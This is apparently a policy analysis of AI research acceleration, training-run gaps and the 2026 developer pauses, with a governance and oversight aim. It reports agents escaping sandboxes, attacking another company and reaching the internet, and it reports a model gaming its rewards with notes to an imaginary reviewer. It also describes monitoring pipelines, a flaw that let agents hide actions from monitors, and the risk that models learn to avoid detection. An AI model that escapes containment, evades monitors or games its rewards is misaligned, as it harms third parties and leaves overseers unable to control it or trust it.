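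The argument starts from returns to research effort of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For AI-driven improvement to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make AI research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point.

The actual gain seems to be lower. Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, the models gave the company's engineers little or no measurable benefit. By the end, engineers reported that the models made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold increase would mean a gain of only about 4 per cent per point.

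They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but the margin is smaller than it looks. An average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the current rate would be 19 per cent per point, already above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, although faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are likely approaching it.

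The developers' own measures all point upwards, though none of them directly measures how much faster research is going:

- Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.
- Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.
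- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much the company values them, but not what they achieved.

Anthropic has since sorted its research into 378 types of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, which is closer to what outsiders need. But it published only overall shares, not the list of task types or their individual ratings.

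Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks. He argues that earlier models miss this important distinction by treating enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. An intelligence explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, while improving capability alone forces the company to spread the same chips over more tasks.

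On Tadepalli's central estimates, both conditions hold, with returns of 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, where the minimum is 1. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to give one. The simulations are more useful for showing that the speed of efficiency progress is worth measuring. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

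His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the 49 per cent figure isn't evidence against the bottleneck argument. Including those shortages would presumably lower that figure.

### Data and the size of training runs

Better algorithms may also need better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as cleaner text for pretraining and better examples for post-training. If so, a lack of good data could hold back AI researchers even if they had plenty of ideas and chips. Other researchers reply that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

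The answer may depend on the type of data. Cleaning up pretraining text seems to give a one-time gain. Post-training data are easier to expand, because AI can help design the exercises used in reinforcement learning. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid acceleration is more likely in such narrow fields than across all useful work. This is only partly reassuring, because AI research includes a lot of programming, and an AI that is good at little else could still speed up the loop in which AI helps improve AI.

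Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found pretraining algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals

**min(A, T) × T,**

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing. The better algorithms have to wait for more compute. When T then doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400. So a hardware delay could hold progress back very effectively and still leave an overhang that is released when the chips arrive.

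### What each view implies for a hardware delay

Algorithms would keep improving during a delay even if humans did all the research, with no feedback loop. If they improved threefold a year, they would contribute slightly more than the 2.6-fold annual growth in compute that would be lost without new chips. On these figures, withholding chips would remove a little less than half of the combined growth.

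If AI takes over the research, returns to software research are above 1 and compute sets no ceiling, a hardware delay would slow progress very little. Forethought equates three years of progress with a thousandfold increase in effective training compute. If software can deliver that in a year, forgoing a 2.6-fold increase in chips hardly matters. An imposed pause would have to restrict research on chips already installed, and the authorities would need to have the restrictions ready before the feedback loop started.

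If returns are below 1, a delay can help, but governments that waited for AI to automate research before stopping deliveries would see the fastest progress just as their pause began. In the example with returns of 0.7, three of the first five doublings happen in the first four months. Later doublings would take longer and longer, so governments that could keep the first year's progress under control would have more time to respond to each one.

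The compute bottleneck is more favourable to a delay, but it only limits how much research can accelerate. Even with r between −1 and −0.4, a large AI workforce could work at two to almost six times today's pace. A six-month delay could then produce one to three years of software progress at the present rate, minus whatever the company loses as ideas become harder to find.

A company could also raise the ceiling without buying more chips. The ceiling is proportional to K, the compute for experiments, and the company can increase K by taking chips from other work. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 already went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the extra chips would have to come mainly from serving customers. A company that used a fifth of its chips for experiments could multiply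 K by up to five if it stopped everything else. It would lose its revenue, but a government running a secret project might accept that.

A shortage of data would slow a project whether or not its new chips arrived on time, so a hardware delay would slow it only a little more. The chips already installed could help end the shortage by generating exercises for post-training.

The strongest case for withholding new hardware is that further progress needs larger training runs. If so, the hardware already installed would limit progress even if algorithms improved. But that stock is far larger than any single training run needs today, so a delay in new hardware would limit training only after someone had combined much of the existing stock.

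## How long the gap between training runs lasts

A better pretraining method doesn't improve a model that already exists, because the old method produced its weights. To benefit, a company has to train a new model from scratch, which takes weeks or months. Engineers can use other discoveries, such as a better prompt, a new tool or a cheaper way of running the same weights, on the day they find them. The more progress depends on discoveries that need retraining, the longer outsiders have between one model and the next.

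The delay would be most valuable if AI took over the research and started the software feedback loop, because each round of improvement might then have to wait about three months for a training run. Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he calls rough. He concludes that retraining would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

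### Why five doublings become six

Davidson starts with a standard economic model in which new ideas get harder to find. On his median estimates, and ignoring retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. This corresponds to a value of 1.25 for returns to software research, slightly above the threshold for acceleration. The true number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten.

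He then adds retraining as a second step. The company improves its software, trains a new model with it, and begins again. To complete this cycle twice as fast, it has to halve the time for both steps. The first five doublings halve the time for software research, and the company uses a sixth to shorten the training run. Normally it would use a twofold gain in training efficiency to get a smarter model from the same compute. Instead, it trains an equally smart model with half the compute, which takes the same chips half as long.

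If software must double N times without retraining, acceleration therefore takes

**(N + 1)/N**

times as long with it. When N is 5, that is only 20 per cent longer. In a very aggressive scenario where N is 1, it is twice as long, so retraining does most to slow the explosions that would otherwise be fastest. All this assumes that engineers can keep spreading the work of training across enough chips as runs get shorter. If they can't, retraining would slow progress much more.

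### The spreadsheet models

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which give much longer delays. Both start when a company has just finished a 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP and the resulting AI can do all AI research. At that point, algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times today's pace.

In the first model, all the chips are used to search for better algorithms, and each improvement takes effect at once. In the second, half the chips are used for this research and the other half continue to train the AI. At first, a day of this extra training adds only a two-hundredth of the original run, which used all the chips for 100 days. Each extra day adds more as the algorithms improve, but after 60 days the AI has still had the equivalent of only 1.6 times its original training. The extra training makes the AI more productive, which speeds up progress.

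The models end when capability becomes infinite. In reality, progress would reach some other limit first. The table gives the months this takes.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If software must double three times to double the pace, retraining adds 11 months after a 100-day first run and five months after a 30-day one. Davidson makes a second extreme assumption in the last row, that software initially doubles every two weeks.

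Retraining adds only 20 per cent to the time in the theory but triples it in the spreadsheet, because the two make different assumptions about the length of training runs. In the theory, companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. By the time software is improving ten times as fast as today, they have cut a 100-day run to about ten days, so retraining causes little delay. The spreadsheet starts with research already ten times as fast, but with a company that has only just finished a run of the old length. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet fits better if AI takes over research suddenly, and the theory if it does so gradually.

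This complicates any plan to use the delay. A sudden takeover would leave more time before the end point, but governments would have had little warning. If the takeover were gradual, they would have years to prepare, but training runs might last only days by the time they needed to act.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if the first AI to automate research takes three months to train. A faster explosion becomes much more plausible if companies have already cut their training runs to a month or less. Large gains from post-training or from running models more efficiently could also speed it up, but he left these out of the models with retraining.

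The spreadsheet is also of limited use for studying a safety window because its "retraining" is continuous. The 16 months contain no point at which one model is finished and the next hasn't started. Progress is slower in that period, but a government would still have to interrupt work already under way. In a variant by Ege Erdil, the company trains each new model from scratch, which is closer to a gap.

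### How long training runs take

Epoch AI has collected the lengths of well-known training runs, including these:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
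| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Training runs got much longer until 2023 and then stayed at about three months. Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much compute as training GPT-4 but slightly less time, because xAI used far more computing power at once.

The length of a run is partly a choice. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, or about once every 31 hours. Companies still train for months because they use their extra chips to build larger models.

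Newer evidence is more limited, but it suggests runs of three months or less. According to a personal blog by alby13 (2026), Elon Musk said in April 2026 that pretraining the largest model at his Colossus 2 data centre would take about two months. Microsoft's report on a smaller model, which Lockwood quotes, gives 51 hours of overhead and 90 per cent productive time on 8,192 chips, which implies a run of about three weeks.

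Very long runs are also wasteful. A company that waits can start with better algorithms and chips, and may overtake a rival that started earlier. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. A simple formula reproduces its central figure of 8.6 months:

**longest worthwhile run = 1/(ln a + ln h) years,**

where a is the yearly improvement in algorithms (3) and h is the yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do (1.35). If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet, the same formula would give about six weeks. A company that expected progress to be this fast would have good reason to avoid a 100-day run, which makes Davidson's 30-day results the safer ones to plan around.

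A government can't rely on the planned length of a run either, because Epoch AI believes that companies can add new chips partway through. If a company doubled its chips on day 50 of a 100-day run and used them all efficiently, it would finish on day 75.

### Why there may be no gap

Companies now release models faster than they could train them one after another. According to Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out at intervals of 28, 84 and 49 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were 73, 70 and 42 days apart. If each model had needed its own three-month pretraining run, the company would have had to start that run before releasing the previous model. Or some of these models may share a base model and differ only in post-training. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a release has a new base.

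Larger steps are less frequent. GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the release of its successor only 75 days later. *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists the successor's knowledge cutoff as 18 May, more than three months before GPT-6 Astra came out. The cutoff doesn't show when training began, but it is consistent with either overlapping runs or a shared base model.

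OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives clearer evidence of overlap. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run, one of those it had been holding back for future versions of Astra. It didn't release the first version until 3 September, so it was already working on the next version while the first was waiting for release.

One company can also pretrain several models at once. BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026) reports Musk's statement that his company was training seven. If seven two-month runs started at even intervals, one would finish about every nine days, and a government might never find the company between runs.

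The growing role of post-training makes the gap even less useful, because a developer can post-train the same model again after each release. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, though this doesn't prove that post-training caused the difference.

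Davidson's first model fits this situation better than its unrealistic assumption of instant improvement suggests. He thinks it suits progress from better prompting, better tools, more efficient inference and perhaps fine-tuning, which is a form of post-training. If most progress came from these sources, his three-doublings case would take closer to five months than 16 to reach the end point.

Models don't yet appear to improve much without their developers' help. *Epoch AI's The Epoch Brief (2026)* reports little evidence that models learn from experience when they repeatedly play a complicated board game. A halt to both pretraining and post-training could therefore hold back most improvement, though engineers could still build better tools around the frozen model.

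### What a stop costs

A company loses little by stopping between runs because no model is left half-trained. It has the finished weights from the last run, and its engineers can keep planning the next one. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run that starts 100 days late can use methods that are about 35 per cent more efficient, which makes up for part of the delay.

Stopping a run at a checkpoint wastes little work. In Microsoft's three-week run, repeating work after returning to a checkpoint took only 6.5 hours in total. But a run that resumes from a checkpoint mostly continues with the methods it started with, so the company benefits less from what its researchers learned during the pause.

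The larger cost is idle chips. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs unused costs $216 million over 30 days and $720 million over 100 days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a company that switched everything off would waste about $3.3 billion in 30 days, which is an upper bound.

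A company that stops one training run doesn't need to leave its chips idle, because it could use them to serve customers or run safety tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work when it held back its largest runs in August 2026. Reusing the chips makes a pause much easier to afford, but it also weakens the pause if the company uses them to post-train its existing model.

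Staff are harder to reassign. The people who run a large cluster are expensive and rivals want to hire them, so a company that can't say when training will resume may lose some of them.

The most important thing a leading company could lose by pausing may be its lead. Epoch AI found that 17 models held the top position on its index between February 2024, when GPT-4 was first overtaken, and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model led for more than 98. By mid-November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra came out, two newer models were at the top.

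A 30-day stop would use up more than half of a seven-week lead, and a 100-day stop would last twice as long as the lead. But this comparison exaggerates the danger to the company, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically meaningful. It also counts a company's own new models as successors. Three of the six longest leads, including GPT-5's, ended when one OpenAI model overtook another.

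Closed models have a longer lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. If every closed developer stopped for 100 days and open-weight developers continued at the same pace, most of that lead would disappear.

### Whether 100 or 30 days is enough

The earlier hypothetical response took 115 days: 60 to detect the danger, 45 to decide and 10 to carry out the stop. The table compares this with the two run lengths in Davidson's spreadsheet, on the assumption that the authorities start work on the day the run begins.

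| Steps still to complete | Time needed | 100-day run | 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, decide and stop | 115 days | 15 days too short | 85 days too short |
| Decide and stop | 55 days | 45 days to spare | 25 days too short |
| Stop only | 10 days | 90 days to spare | 20 days to spare |

A 100-day run leaves enough time to respond if evaluators have already established that the next model would be dangerous. A 30-day run leaves enough time only if the government has also decided in advance what it will do, for example by ordering inspectors to stop any run above a certain size. If companies shorten their runs as Davidson's theory predicts, the 100-day run will take only 50 days once the pace of progress has doubled, and a response that takes 55 days will come too late.

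Testing checkpoints during the run would let evaluators examine the partly trained model, but it would use up time. If they could first see dangerous abilities halfway through a 100-day run, the government would have 50 days left, but it needs 55 to decide and stop the run.

If two weeks of post-training could make the existing model dangerous, only the 10-day response would be fast enough, and the government would have to be ready to use it whenever the company began another round.

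## How developers have paused their own training

A developer can stop a training run much faster than a government could, because its own staff control the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

### From an alert to a stopped run

Before a company stops a run, it has to notice a problem, judge whether it is real, and have someone with enough authority give the order. The company also needs a condition for restarting, because otherwise the pause will end when the pressure to resume becomes too strong.

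OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors reinforcement learning, and tests in which its stronger models can use tools:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a *token*, a short piece of text.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions.
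3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors picking up something worrying.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

The last step matters most because it means the activity stops when there is doubt. Staff on duty can also act without waiting for a senior executive. But the rule covers only the activity that set off the alarm, and OpenAI did not say who can order a wider pause or end one.

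When an agent escaped its restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to a Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In the hypothetical response used earlier, detection took 60 days. However, OpenAI's monitors look for forbidden actions, so they could miss a model that can now design a pathogen but hasn't tried to. A company therefore still needs to test what its models can do.

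Both the monitors and the people who review their warnings can fail. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At Anthropic, the software correctly flagged some faulty training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that these exercises stayed in training longer than they should have.

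Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. If a company monitored everything a cluster did for a year at that rate, the extra compute would equal 73 days of the cluster's work, about five times what would be lost in a complete two-week shutdown. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so it uses less than this, but a permanent safeguard can easily take up more compute than a short pause would leave idle.

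### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

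It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Meanwhile, its staff attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring to more of the company's work. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of the agents in the July incident ran on an internal research model. A pause limited to models meant for release might not have covered that model, although the restrictions on running code probably did.

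OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer because it first wanted to confirm in smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Using small runs to decide whether a large one is safe is sensible, though it also means that capability research never fully stopped.

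The pause probably cost much less than the roughly $101 million it would cost to leave 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks at the GPU price used earlier. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the compute cost of investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also had plenty of other uses for its chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that demand for Astra had left the company so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

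Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her argument that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not just delay for a fixed period. On that view, two weeks could be too long or far too short, and what matters is who decides that the company has met the standard, which in August was OpenAI itself.

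### The September pause

The incident on 20 September was less serious than the one in July. An agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI responded with a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the public service for software developers kept running.

OpenAI also abandoned the affected run. 千龙网 reported that the training process already penalised this kind of escape, so the company planned a new run with more measures to keep the model within its instructions. A new run costs more than resuming from a checkpoint, but it makes sense if the developers suspect that the model has learned a bad habit and don't know when it began.

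Before resuming training, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

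The test was demanding and found flaws, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided when the results were good enough. Three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood still had not checked whether OpenAI had fixed the flaws found in their separate review.

Outsiders also learned late that the pause had begun and ended. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, five days after it began, and The Straits Times reported the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that stopped its own work in response to OpenAI's announcement could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

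Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Holding back a release doesn't prevent internal use, and OpenAI's July and September incidents both began inside the company. The delay for customers was fairly short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

### Anthropic's pauses

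In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests because of a mistake in an outside tester's setup. The company paused external security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones.

For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. It used the time to build an automatic monitor that detects attempts to escape. During tests, the monitor blocks the forbidden action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify it for training, because a model that loses rewards whenever it is caught might learn to avoid detection. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

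Anthropic had already used smaller interruptions that year. In February it noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards. The model addressed notes to an imaginary reviewer and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour appeared and lost three days of training. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while staff repaired them. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

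On 30 November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced a pause that wasn't prompted by an incident. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to working on safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the delay.

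He also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic can use a new frontier model to help build its successors. The wait is aimed at the software feedback loop, and would make a three-month round of that loop about 15 per cent longer. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reported that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Fourteen days would cover only the final shutdown in the hypothetical 115-day response, while 60 to 90 days would also cover the decision.

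| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents attacked another company; early signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Agent reached the internet | Models entered real systems during tests | No incident; company wanted stronger safeguards |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Higher-risk training environments; some security tests | Pretraining of the next model |
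| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | ChatGPT and service for software developers | Lower-risk environments | Smaller-scale research |
| Length | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | 11 days | Several weeks, longer for some environments | At least six weeks |
| Restart condition | New security requirements and evidence from smaller runs | Repairs after agents tested the defences | New monitor, plus manual review for some environments | Company satisfied with progress on safety |
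| Outside verification | OpenAI said it would involve outside organisations later | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes to flaws they found earlier | METR review planned | METR had agreed in October to evaluate models and safety practices |

### What written policies require

Most of these pauses began after something had gone wrong. The companies' written policies are supposed to work earlier, by requiring safeguards when a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

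OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, so missing safeguards can be a reason to stop training. One way for a model to reach Critical in hacking is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

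OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It then required its strictest security for all work on the model. On 18 August it reported that much of this work was still on hold until staff had moved it to more secure systems. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a capability assessment delaying development. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, after judging its safeguards sufficient. Under its policy, a dangerous capability doesn't require a pause if the company believes it can control the risk.

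Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped this commitment in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards, but stronger ones, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

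The old pledge always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. If it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave the company an incentive to overlook danger, since declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

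The second reason applies to any policy in which a company's own tests can force it to stop, and is a good argument for letting outsiders run the tests. The first is a real problem, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have kept more of the commitments that placed little burden on it. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board to approve the deployment of very capable models. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new transparency measures. Still, they came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

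Anthropic paused some of its training twice after dropping the pledge, so a developer can pause without one. But the company chose the scope of these pauses itself and limited them to parts of its work. Its old policy called for stopping both development and deployment for as long as the required safeguards were missing.

The new policy is particularly weak for AI that automates AI research. The previous policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. The threshold is now a model that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. When a model reaches it, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety plan, but it describes those goals as non-binding. So the software feedback loop could start, and the policy wouldn't require anyone to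 stop it.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk. A regular schedule makes it harder to put off an awkward assessment, but Anthropic has often released new models at shorter intervals. If post-training began just after a quarterly assessment and made a model dangerous within two weeks, the next assessment would come about 11 weeks later. Tests before each training run and before internal use would catch more. Amodei has proposed making such risk assessments a legal requirement.

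### A plan for pausing together

Pausing is easier for a company if its rivals pause too. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to organise this:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
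3. Other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under outside supervision.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which could be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

Only the third step goes beyond what the companies' own policies require. It is also hard to define, because somebody has to decide which models are similar enough to count. Alaga and Schuett leave this open, along with the level of danger that should trigger a pause. To make pausing easier, they suggest that developers plan other uses for their chips and avoid promising release dates.

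They describe four versions of the plan.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | Outside auditor | Other developers, through financial penalties | Developers together |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
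| Legal requirement | Outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regard the voluntary version as a stopgap. A contract is stronger, but a company could break it and pay the penalty. They find the shared auditor especially promising because every developer would face the same tests and no government would have to pass a law first. In the long run they want a legal requirement.

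Any pausing scheme in which one company's failed test stops the others gives companies an incentive to cheat. A company could trigger a pause to catch up if it is behind, or to protect its lead if it is ahead. Alaga and Schuett's main safeguards are transparent testing and whistleblower protection. A shared auditor would also help, because no company could then trigger a pause with its own test results.

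### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes the contract version risky. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. A court could see a joint pause as companies agreeing to produce less. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts might not accept the pause's public benefit as a defence.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The subscribers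 did not object to a company slowing down by itself.

Lawyers disagree about how strong this kind of case is. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies made things worse for themselves by talking about slowing down when they could have agreed on safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe. Holland & Knight think an existing American law on joint research offers only partial protection.

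Shared safety standards are risky if companies treat them as a maximum. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would need to leave each other free to take more precautions than the standard requires.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the government said the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. That is true of measures a company takes alone. Until a court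 or Congress settles the matter, voluntary pausing is the safest option legally, though it is the version Alaga and Schuett like least.

### How the plan compares with 2026

One part of the voluntary version worked when OpenAI's public account of the July attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents. This required no contract or private contact between the companies, an approach Alaga and Schuett had suggested for avoiding antitrust problems.

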